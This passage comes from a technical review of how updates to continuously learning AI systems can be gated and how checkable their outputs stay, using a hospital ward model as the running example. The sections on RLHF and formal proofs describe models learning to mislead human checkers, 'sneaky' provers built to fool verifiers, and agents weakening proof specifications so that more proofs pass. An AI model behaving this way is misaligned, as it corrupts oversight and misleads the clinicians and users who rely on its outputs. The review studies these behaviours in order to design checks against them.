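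The gate also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the simple rule delivered 59.5 updates with a real gain of more than half a point, and the gate delivered 24.9. Across the collections, the gate kept between 34% and 80% of such updates. The older alternatives had similar error rates. Setting aside a third or a half of the records for judging alone delivered only 13 to 16 of these updates per 100 decisions. A standard statistical test, adapted to repeat the choice of update within each split of the data, delivered about 30, with 2.3% false improvements. The evidence is therefore stronger for separating choice from judgement and allowing for chance than for this particular gate.

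### What the clinical tasks added

Twelve of the tasks used health data from six sources, including breast screening, intensive-care admissions and two large US health surveys. Sunaryono scored them by net benefit, which at the chosen setting treats one extra correct alert as worth four false alarms. False improvements made up 20.0% of the updates accepted by the simple rule and none of the 1,199 accepted by the gate. In one task, identifying kidney disease from survey answers, all 133 updates the simple rule accepted were false improvements.

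This evidence is weaker than it looks from the totals. All the simple rule's errors came from the two surveys, and when Sunaryono compared the six sources instead of the 12 tasks, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.17). The experiment was also a second attempt, after an earlier run with a different score failed the study's own criterion on the same tasks. With some other scores, the simple rule was rarely wrong, so the gate had few errors to prevent.

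The updates that passed also raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 correct alerts and 197 false alarms. If four false alarms cancel one correct alert, the net gain is about 42 correct alerts. A ward that could not respond to four times as many alerts would have good reason to refuse such an update, even though it improved the agreed score. Part of the gain came from correcting the existing model's threshold, which did not suit the clinical purpose.

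For a system that learns from field data, the larger limitation of these experiments is the kind of update they tested. Most of Sunaryono's candidates adjusted thresholds or mixed existing models. For models with retuned training settings, the gate still reduced false improvements but met the study's criterion in only two of 12 tests, because it accepted too few updates to establish a low error rate. The held-out records also came from the same datasets as the rest, so the experiments did not test whether an update would stay better as patients changed.

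### Labelling only the disagreements

Sunaryono's gate needs a correct answer for all 1,800 records. Balachandran's gate, DISCERN, can need far fewer, because any difference in accuracy between two versions must come from patients on whom they disagree. If the versions give the same output for a patient, they are either both right or both wrong.

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate process the same 10,000 hospital stays in shadow running and give different outputs for 100 of them, or 1%. At worst, the incumbent was right and the candidate wrong about all 100, making the candidate one percentage point less accurate. The true rate of disagreement might be higher than in this sample, so DISCERN uses an anytime-valid upper bound, which here is about 1.5%. If the hospital tolerates an accuracy loss of two percentage points, the candidate passes without anyone looking up an outcome.

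This reasoning bounds the fall in accuracy, but accuracy is the wrong measure for the ward model. All 100 changed outputs could be for deteriorating patients whom the incumbent had caught. The candidate would then catch 314 of the year's 460 deteriorations instead of 414, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 68% while accuracy fell by one point. The hospital could rule out a two-point fall in sensitivity without labels only if the versions disagreed on at most nine of the 10,000 stays. It could instead weight missed deteriorations more heavily in the score, but approving an update without labels would then require proportionally fewer disagreements.

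If the versions disagree too often for approval without labels, DISCERN selects a random sample of the disagreements for labelling and gives each labelled case extra weight to represent the unlabelled ones. It approves the candidate once it has enough evidence that any loss is below the tolerance, and raises an alarm once it has enough evidence that the candidate is worse. In theory, when two versions disagree on 10% of inputs, this takes roughly a tenth as many labels as labelling a random sample of all inputs. Balachandran proves that no method with the same guarantee can do much better.

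### What DISCERN saved in practice

Balachandran replayed recorded data through 785 pairs of old and new model versions. In 715 pairs, the update changed only the final layer of a classifier for text, documents or images. The other 70 pairs were small language models trained to classify text. Some updates were routine, such as retraining from a different random start, and others used deliberately corrupted labels. In the main experiment, DISCERN raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of the 660 runs where the new version was at least two points worse than the old one. It raised no alarms in the 2,406 runs where the new version was no worse.

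Some harmful updates looked routine. Halving the rank of the final layer's parameter matrix, a form of compression, cut accuracy by a median of 14 points. Storing the parameters with fewer digits, another form of compression and a common way to make a model cheaper to run, hardly changed accuracy.

In 163 runs, the update was harmless but disagreed with the incumbent too often to be approved without labels. With a one-point tolerance, DISCERN approved these updates after a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the inputs to label were chosen at random.

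Balachandran reports that harmless updates passed without any labels 98% of the time in a pilot and in 56% of 1,672 runs in the main experiment. The pilot used a two-point tolerance and up to 20,000 unlabelled inputs per update. The main experiment runs used a one-point tolerance, which is harder to meet because the upper bound on disagreement has to fall below one point instead of two. In about 90% of those runs, the versions disagreed on 1% of inputs or fewer, yet many still used some labels, likely because DISCERN starts labelling disagreements while it is still estimating how common they are. Nine runs in ten needed no more than 188 labels.

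Neither percentage predicts how often a system that learns from field data could avoid labelling. Across the seven types of harmless update in the main experiment, typical disagreement ranged from almost zero to about 0.3%, because the updates barely changed the model. If a model learns something useful from an update, more of its outputs should change. The language models, which were retrained more realistically, disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of inputs.

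The guarantee also depends on how the hospital chooses cases to label. If staff review a disagreement because the patient collapsed, that case cannot count towards the test, since the outcome influenced the choice. When Balachandran simulated drift as sudden bursts of change, DISCERN's 95% interval missed the true average difference at some point in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5% of the restarted intervals. However, a hospital with 10,000 stays a year would take more than ten weeks to collect 2,000, and would have retrained the ward model at least twice by then.

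### Changes outside the declared scope

A limit on total disagreement makes little sense for an update that is supposed to change something. Change plans in the US and the EU's exemption for predetermined changes instead rely on an update making the changes the provider declared and no others. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates to language models do this.

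In one method, the developer defines a scope for the update before training, such as medical questions, which is called a declared change envelope. The developer also publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would expose any later edit. After training, the old and new versions process the same inputs, and leakage is the share of decisions outside the scope that the update changed. Leakage can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The developer has to commit to the scope first because anyone who defined it afterwards could fit it to whatever had changed. The size of the scope also matters, since a scope that covers every input has no leakage.

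Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas and trained narrow updates on several open models. For the medicine, law and news classification updates, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were within the update's declared scope.

The medical update to a model called Qwen shows how accuracy figures can miss changes in a model's answers. The update changed 22.1% of answers to medical questions and 9.9% of answers to non-medical ones. Because non-medical questions were far more common, they accounted for two-thirds of all the changed answers. Of every 1,000 non-medical questions, roughly 44 went from a wrong answer to a right one, 33 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy on these questions therefore rose by 1.1 points, and a provider that reported only accuracy would have described this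 as a small improvement.

For the news update, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen to file science and technology articles under business, and it did so for about 83% of them. The update also changed 21.8% of decisions on unrelated questions and lowered accuracy on those questions by 10.5 points. In the training examples, science was always option D and business was always option C, so the model had partly learned to pick the letter C. Shuffling the options during training reduced the share of unrelated decisions that changed to 7.9%.

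Some answers change even without an update. Rerunning the unmodified Qwen with its questions grouped differently for processing changed 0.7% of its decisions because of tiny rounding differences. A leakage test therefore cannot certify a limit below this background rate.

### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely followed how far an update had shifted the model's answer probabilities on questions outside the scope. The usual precautions, such as replay and a penalty for changing the parameters, do not control those shifts directly, and in the medical and news updates these two left leakage at 6.5% to 20.4%.

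Anchoring controls leakage. The developer collects unlabelled questions in the format the model will receive in use and adds a training penalty when the new version's answer probabilities on them differ from the incumbent's. This cut leakage from Qwen's medical update from 9.9% to 3.3%, or to 1.4% with a stronger penalty, and leakage from the news update from 21.8% to 1.6%. Anchored updates for medicine, law and news on the two main models all passed a test that leakage was below 5%, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions, while none of the corresponding unanchored updates passed.

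Anchoring can also reduce the improvement the developer wanted. On the full set of medical questions, it cut Qwen's gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Usama and Qadir later tested 13 anchored updates on questions they had set aside, and 12 met the 5% limit. For three of those 12, however, they could not confirm that the update had improved anything inside its scope. An unchanged model would also pass a leakage test, so developers need a separate test of whether the update did its job. Updates to another model, Mistral, usually failed the 5% test even with anchoring.

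Small changes outside each update's scope add up over a series of updates. After four updates without anchoring, Qwen gave a different answer from the original model on 19.0% of questions outside all four scopes, and Llama, the other main model, did so on 41.1%. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. The guaranteed limit on total drift is the sum of the limits for each update, so with a limit of 5% per update, it reaches 100% after 20 updates.

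A more basic problem with the ward model is that its change plan describes an intended effect, fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity, whereas a declared scope must be a range of inputs, such as patients on surgical wards. If retraining may change the alert for any patient, every patient is in scope, so there are no inputs outside it where leakage could be measured. The test therefore suits targeted updates better than general retraining.

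### Groups that an average can hide

A low overall leakage rate can also hide severe damage to a particular group of facts. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on 400 deliberately false facts, with anchoring. Leakage was 5.3% overall, but the update changed about nine in ten answers on closely related facts that it should have left alone. They recommend declaring important groups and testing each one separately.

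In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) test whether a model update maintains output quality on each slice, a group of cases that the developer defines in advance, such as patients over 80. The current model and the update process the same test cases. The results must show that the update's quality on every slice is no more than a set tolerance below the current model's. Otherwise, the current model stays in use.

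One rule for updates releases them unless a test detects a loss larger than the tolerance. Another releases them only if a test shows that any loss is within the tolerance. The two rules lead to very different decisions when data are scarce, because a noisy test seldom detects anything. Suppose an update lowers a slice's score by 20 points, the tolerance is five points and the standard error of the measurement is ten points. The first rule would release the update 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

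Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that exceeded a two-point tolerance by 0.2 points on one of 32 slices, with 512 test cases per slice. The first rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The first rule released the update so often partly because such a small breach is hard to detect, and partly because a developer has to make each test less sensitive to harm to avoid false alarms across 32 tests. The second rule needs no such adjustment. It releases a harmful update only if the update passes on the slice it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other slices there are.

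The drawback is again that good updates can fail. When Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that improved every slice by one point, it passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice instead of 512, it passed essentially every time. Trying again on the same cases isn't a safe solution, because repeated attempts can let a harmful update through. When they tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data without correcting for the repeated attempts, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for them reduced this to 3.0%.

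Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on real models, using small networks trained to read handwritten digits and treating each digit as a slice. No update passed the gate in any of the ten runs, although further training had raised average accuracy in five of them. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test cases, whereas the general-purpose bound they used would require about 6,658 cases per slice to narrow the margin of error to the three-point tolerance. A hospital with 460 deteriorations a year would need more than 14 years to collect that many, even if all its patients formed a single slice. Zhang and colleagues note that more specialised tests might need fewer cases, but dividing 460 deteriorations among several groups would leave little data for any test.

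### Why one approval does not imply another

The four gates can reach different verdicts on the same update without any of them being wrong, because they test different properties.

| Gate | Question | Labels needed | Main assumptions | Outputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BRIDGE* | Is the update better by more than a margin? | All records used for the decision, 1,800 in the main experiments | Future cases resemble the labelled ones | Category labels, such as alert or no alert |
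| DISCERN, by Balachandran | Is any loss of average accuracy below a tolerance? | None if the versions rarely disagree; otherwise a sample of disagreements | Inputs are stable; outcomes do not influence which cases get labels | Predictions scored against a correct answer |
| Declared change envelopes, by Usama and Qadir | Did the update change few decisions outside its scope? | None | The developer fixed the scope before training; test inputs represent real use and played no part in training | Decisions that software can compare, such as a chosen option |
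| Slice-by-slice certification, by Zhang and colleagues | Is any loss within tolerance for every group? | Enough in every group | The developer fixed the groups in advance; test cases are independent and new | Any output with a score between fixed limits |

A ward model one point less accurate than the incumbent could pass DISCERN with a two-point tolerance but should fail Sunaryono's gate, which requires a gain. A candidate that is three points more accurate for 80% of patients and five points less accurate for the other 20% has an average gain of 1.4 points. It could pass Sunaryono's gate but should fail a slice test that covers the second group. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy outside medicine but changed a tenth of the answers there, so it could pass a test of average accuracy and still fail a leakage test. An update that changes nothing outside its scope could still make answers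 within that scope worse.

Some conclusions do carry over from all inputs to a subset of them. If two versions disagree on only 1% of all inputs and the declared scope covers 20% of them, leakage (the disagreement rate outside that scope) cannot exceed 1.25%. But if the same 1% falls entirely within a group that makes up 5% of patients, a fifth of that group's outputs have changed. A regulator therefore learns little from being told that a model passed the update gate unless the provider also states the property tested, the tolerance and the population.

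A provider could require a candidate to pass several gates. This would cover more kinds of failure, but each gate blocks some good updates, so together they would block more. For the ward model, a test of sensitivity against a fixed standard seems the most important, with slice tests only for the few groups with enough deteriorations to support them.

### Where the guarantees stop

Most of the experiments concern outputs that are decisions, such as an alert, a category or a chosen option. Usama and Qadir also tested longer text by giving their models 2,000 prompts from ordinary chat conversations and having a language model judge whether two responses had substantively the same content. When they reran the unmodified models with requests grouped differently, 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's were judged to have changed in substance. This can happen because a rounding difference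 can alter one word, and every later word depends on the words before it.

Even without an update, 11% or more of responses appear to change, so no test can show that an update changed fewer than 5%. Unanchored updates changed the substance of 40% to 51% of responses. Anchoring reduced this to about 23% to 29% for Qwen and 28% to 40% for Llama, but no version met a limit of 5% or 10%. Usama and Qadir did not check the judge against human readers, so some of the apparent changes may be the judge's mistakes. They suggest it would help to use software that gives identical results however it groups requests.

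Short written answers were easier to certify. When the models wrote out their answers to multiple-choice questions, five of six anchored updates still met the 5% limit with the main test. The difficulty therefore depends less on whether the output is written text than on whether software can reduce that text to a decision and compare the decisions.

The other gates have related limits. Sunaryono's gate works only with scores calculated from category labels. DISCERN reduces the number of labels needed only if the two versions often give identical outputs, but Qwen's chat responses differed in wording 83% of the time even without an update. Balachandran excludes chat responses scored by a judge from the guarantee. Slice-by-slice certification could in principle use a clinician's rating of each text, but it would need many ratings for every group, and Zhang and colleagues did not try it on text.

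These gates can test the ward model's alerts but not the written reasons that come with them. If two versions flagged the same patient but gave different reasons, one of them wrong, a gate that compared only the alerts would record no change.

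## Experiments on whether people can check an output

Software cannot yet reliably compare two versions' written reasons, so the staff who read them have to judge them. An update could make this harder even if the ward model is wrong no more often than before, because its wrong reasons might be more convincing. A test of quality alone would not detect this, so researchers have also measured how easily people can check an output.

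### Measuring how checkable an output is

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for systems that answer questions with links to web pages. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. An auditor needs both, because a response that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

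If V statements need support and the citations fully support S of them, then

recall = S / V

If the response contains N citations, then

precision = (F + P) / N

F is the number of citations that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

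Suppose the ward model flags a patient at noon and explains why in four statements, most of them linked to entries in her record.

| Statement | Entries cited | What the entries show |
|---|---|---|
| Her breathing rate has risen from 16 to 26 since 6 a.m. | 6 a.m. observations; noon observations | 16 in the first, 26 in the second |
| Her systolic blood pressure is below 100 | Noon observations; medication chart | 96 in the observations; nothing relevant in the chart |
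| Her kidney function is getting worse | Morning blood test | No change from the day before |
| She had a heart attack last year | None | Nothing to check |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Of the five citations, the noon observations support the whole blood pressure statement, and the two breathing-rate entries each support half of the breathing-rate statement, so precision is (1 + 2) / 5, or 60%. F1 is 55%.

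These scores measure whether statements are supported, not whether they are true. The patient may well have had a heart attack, but a nurse would have to search the record to find out. The kidney statement lowers recall by the same amount as the heart attack statement, although it is false and could lead to the wrong treatment. Even a perfect score would show only that the facts are in the record, not that the model raised the alert because of them or that the patient will deteriorate.

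Recall also depends on which statements an auditor counts. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world, however obvious. The audit method for research assistants in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) first drops sentences that do not need a citation. If the statement about the heart attack were dropped as background, the same reason's recall would rise from 50% to 67%.

Other measures come from watching people check outputs. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that checkers accept. Suppose clinicians spend a minute on each of 400 reasons, and a slower expert review later finds that 60 were wrong. If the clinicians accepted 18 of those 60, their false acceptance rate is 30%. If they also rejected 17 of the 340 good reasons, their overall accuracy is 91%. A clinician who approved everything without reading it would still score 85% on accuracy, so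 the false acceptance rate should be reported separately.

Staff will skip a check that takes too long. The ward model raises about 2,000 alerts a year, so each extra minute per check adds about 33 hours to the ward's yearly workload.

### Audits of cited answers

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 people judged the responses. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

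Responses that raters found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answer with irrelevant material. The audit did not involve retraining, but it gives providers a reason to be careful with users' helpfulness ratings, since an update that raised them could make the citations worse.

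AI tools have since taken on longer research tasks, searching many pages and writing a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research assistants on 130 questions. Software extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

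For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right topic would therefore accept many unsupported claims.

Citations did not always improve with newer models. Scores on support for claims fell in two of three comparisons, from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6 and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet's score rose from 52% to 59%. These were separate releases, not updates from field data, and the models differed in how many sources they cited.

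Searching more also made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could use its search tools. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when the limit was two and 17% when it was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, but Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. An update to the surrounding software that allowed more searches could therefore make a system's reports much harder to trust, even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

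The exact percentages deserve some caution. The judge counted claims it was uncertain about as unsupported, so the failures include more than outright contradictions. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, which would lower a model's score if the citation applied only to the last sentence. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts. If they disagreed with a fifth of 100 verdicts, the margin of error on that disagreement rate would be about eight percentage points.

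Other audits found quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. The same paper separates citations that do not support the claim from citations to pages that do not exist. Software can easily detect a nonexistent page, but somebody has to read a real page to find out whether it supports the claim.

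Results for leading systems range from 39% to 94%, so a provider's statement that its citations are "94% accurate" means little unless the provider also reports the questions, the counting rules and the judge. Repeating the same audit on successive versions is more informative, because a bias in the method affects all versions similarly, as long as the judge does not favour one version's style.

When a score falls, the provider also needs to know why. Research assistants often have several agents, or model-driven components, such as one that searches and one that writes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* scores each agent separately, using about 200 sentences per agent from 20 research tasks in each of three open-source systems. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of up to seven points, so it can detect a large decline in an agent after an update but not a slight one.

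### What training for approval does to checkers

A provider that learns from field data will often have no better measure of output quality than users' approval. The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss certain mistakes, the main model can score higher by making them.

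*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real checkers. One small open model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The checkers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

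Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers from slower sources. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each reading question, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. They trained two versions of the reading model, one using ratings from this task and the other using general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
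|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first reading experiment, the checkers ended up doing worse than chance. Checkers put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

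The wrong outputs were more convincing after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some written after training passed every test. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their tests.

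Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the code and found serious faults in the reading experiments. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being correct. They also found that the main model received passages cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by learning to persuade. When they corrected these problems in the experiment with general preferences, they found no evidence for the original claim.

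That removes most of the support for one row of the table and weakens the other reading result, which used the same task. Chandna and colleagues did not examine the programming experiment. The reward in that experiment was crude, since a program needed to pass only the two easiest tests, but it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). Chandna and colleagues also say they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

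A reward model that has never seen the passage resembles a busy nurse who clicks "useful" on a reason without opening the patient's record. If a provider retrained the ward model on those clicks, as some live products do with their users' reactions, it would recreate the conditions that Chandna and colleagues criticised. The corrected experiment suggests that a better-informed reward can avoid the problem, so the provider would have to measure whether the reasons had become misleading.

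When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the share of correct outputs rose and the wrong ones misled people far less often. For the ward's written reasons, this would mean training on verdicts from clinicians who had compared each statement with the record. These verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, but a small number of them may be more useful for training than thousands of clicks.

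### Training for answers that are easier to check

Rewarding correctness has a side effect of its own, because a model can arrive at the right answer through steps that nobody can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train for legibility, meaning reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They used one model as a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller one as a verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. The training repeats three steps:

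1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier harder examples in the next round.

The helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then gave people limited time to judge the solutions. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, although the small verifier was the only checker used in training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

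The first result suggests a practical method for systems that learn in use, because a provider can run a small verifier on every update but cannot have clinicians check every one. The second shows that the benefit depends on what the prover gains when its answer is accepted. A system rewarded only for acceptance has the same incentive as the sneaky prover whenever it is wrong. The method also needs correct answers to train on, so it suits tasks where the provider already knows them. It would need expert-checked cases before it could help with the ward's reasons.

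People can also get help checking an output, such as from a second model that criticises it or writes tests for it. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches careless mistakes may catch few of the mistakes that remain after a model has been trained on human ratings.

Some of the effort of checking an output depends on how the system presents it rather than on training. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research assistants should link each key claim to the specific evidence for it, show contradictions between sources, and keep the effort of checking low. A log of everything the system did is a poor substitute because it may not show which source supports which claim. On the ward, a link that opens the 6 a.m. and noon observations side by side would let a nurse check the breathing rate in seconds.

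### Proofs that a program can check

With a machine-checked proof, software does most of the checking instead of a person. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, and then a proof that the program always does it. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring this method into mainstream software engineering. A language model may invent a step that does not follow, but this does no harm because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

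The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but cover only the inputs they try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks.

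OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody has to, because Rocq checks every line. The search for proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and Claude patched those it found. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the programs that needed no changes and has invited outsiders to check them. That part of its claim is strictly verifiable, because anyone with a computer can repeat the test.

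Unlike the other checks, a proof stays valid as the system keeps learning, because it concerns the output and its checker does not depend on the model that wrote that output. If a coding assistant delivered a program with a valid proof in January and changed its parameters every five hours, the proof would still be valid in June, while January's test results for the model itself would be long out of date.

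However, the proof covers only programs that run as a single thread, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. It rules out crashes but doesn't show that the program does its job. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the remaining bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, the hospital's alert software could send every alert to the wrong ward without crashing, and a no-crash proof would still hold.

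### Whether the specification is the right one

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) identifies two things that no checker can verify: whether the mathematical model matches the real program, and whether the specification matches what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that specialises in formal verification.

A small piece of algebra illustrates the problem. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is nine times as large, or 45. Researchers gave a language model the false claim that 3^(x+2) is 51 and asked for a formal version. The model wrote one in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version of the false claim was provable. A checker would correctly accept that proof.

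This kind of failure is common when a model writes the statements as well as the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the checker, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, language models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code. In a third study, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications, so they are only a partial safeguard.

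Anthropic's project avoided some of this. Claude had to prove properties taken from existing fuzz tests, so it did not choose what to prove, and it worked on compiled programs instead of its own description of the source code. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes working on compiled programs because fewer things can go wrong, but notes that people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants developers to say which properties they verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

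*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Dalal at the cryptography company Succinct, describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems from 30 pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. The exercise gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal does not consider it a suitable substitute for thorough peer review.

Continuous learning adds a risk here. Tolmach and Klaus observe that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. If a provider retrained a coding model on which proofs passed, and let the same model write the specifications, the pass rate could rise while the specifications required less and less of the code. The obvious defence is for someone else to finalise the specification before the model starts work, just as a developer can commit to an update's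 scope before training.

Most of the ward model cannot be proved correct. Engineers could prove that the software converts units correctly, or that a score above the threshold always produces an alert. But nobody can write an exact specification of a patient who is about to deteriorate, so people still have to wait for the outcome to check the forecast, and someone still has to read the written reason to check it.

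### Testing checkability at every update

Each update can change how easily people can check the outputs, so the update gate should measure this as well as quality. One can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose 15% of the ward model's reasons are wrong and staff accept 30% of the wrong ones. Then 4.5% of all reasons are wrong and accepted, or about 90 a year. An update cuts the share of wrong reasons to 12%, but staff now accept 48% of them, a rise like the one in the programming experiment. Wrong reasons that staff accept now make up 5.8% of the total, or about 115 a year. A gate that measured only quality would approve this update because fewer reasons are wrong.

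The test can follow the design of Wen and colleagues' study. Experts with no time limit first decide which outputs are wrong. Checkers then work under the time limits they face in practice, without knowing which version wrote an output, and see each case only once. The test compares false acceptance rates on cases that both versions got wrong, so that a difference reflects how convincing the errors are and not how hard the cases were.

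To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, the hospital would need about 110 wrong reasons from each version. If 15% of reasons are wrong, clinicians would have to read more than 700 reasons per version. At a minute each, that would take about 12 hours per version, and the expert review would take much longer. The hospital would not have to wait for new patients, though, because both versions can write reasons for stored records, which contain the information needed to check them.

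Planting errors by altering a figure or a citation in a correct reason is cheaper because it needs no expert review. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones a model has learned to make. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on their own model, whose errors had arisen through ordinary training. A provider could therefore run a quick test with planted errors at each monthly update and a full study of the model's own errors once or twice a year. A provider that released a version every five hours could automate the citation scores for each version but would have to spread the human checks across many versions.

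Refusing every update that makes errors harder to spot would be too strict. If an update raised the false acceptance rate to 48% but cut wrong reasons from 15% to 8%, only 3.8% of all reasons would be wrong and still get past the staff, fewer than before. The hospital should probably accept that update if the 8% came from experts who had compared the reasons with the records. If it came from hurried staff approving the reasons, the persuasive errors that raised the false acceptance rate would also have inflated the quality score.

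The provider should also report each result alongside those for the original version, because a series of small losses in checkability can add up, as small losses of sensitivity do. It should keep the checkers' verdicts out of the training data, as it should with a model judge's verdicts.

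## Evidence from systems in use

Some companies already retrain their products on user reactions. In some laboratory experiments, training on this kind of signal made wrong answers harder to spot. The companies' accounts cover conditions that no experiment reproduces, in which huge numbers of people rely on the outputs. But each company chose which problems to describe and which figures to publish.

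### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor's training method is a form of continuous learning. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how the company uses it for Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor had first tried it on Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Software in the programmer's editor records how people respond to the current version's work.
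2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards, which are scores for good and bad behaviour.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters towards behaviour that earns higher rewards.
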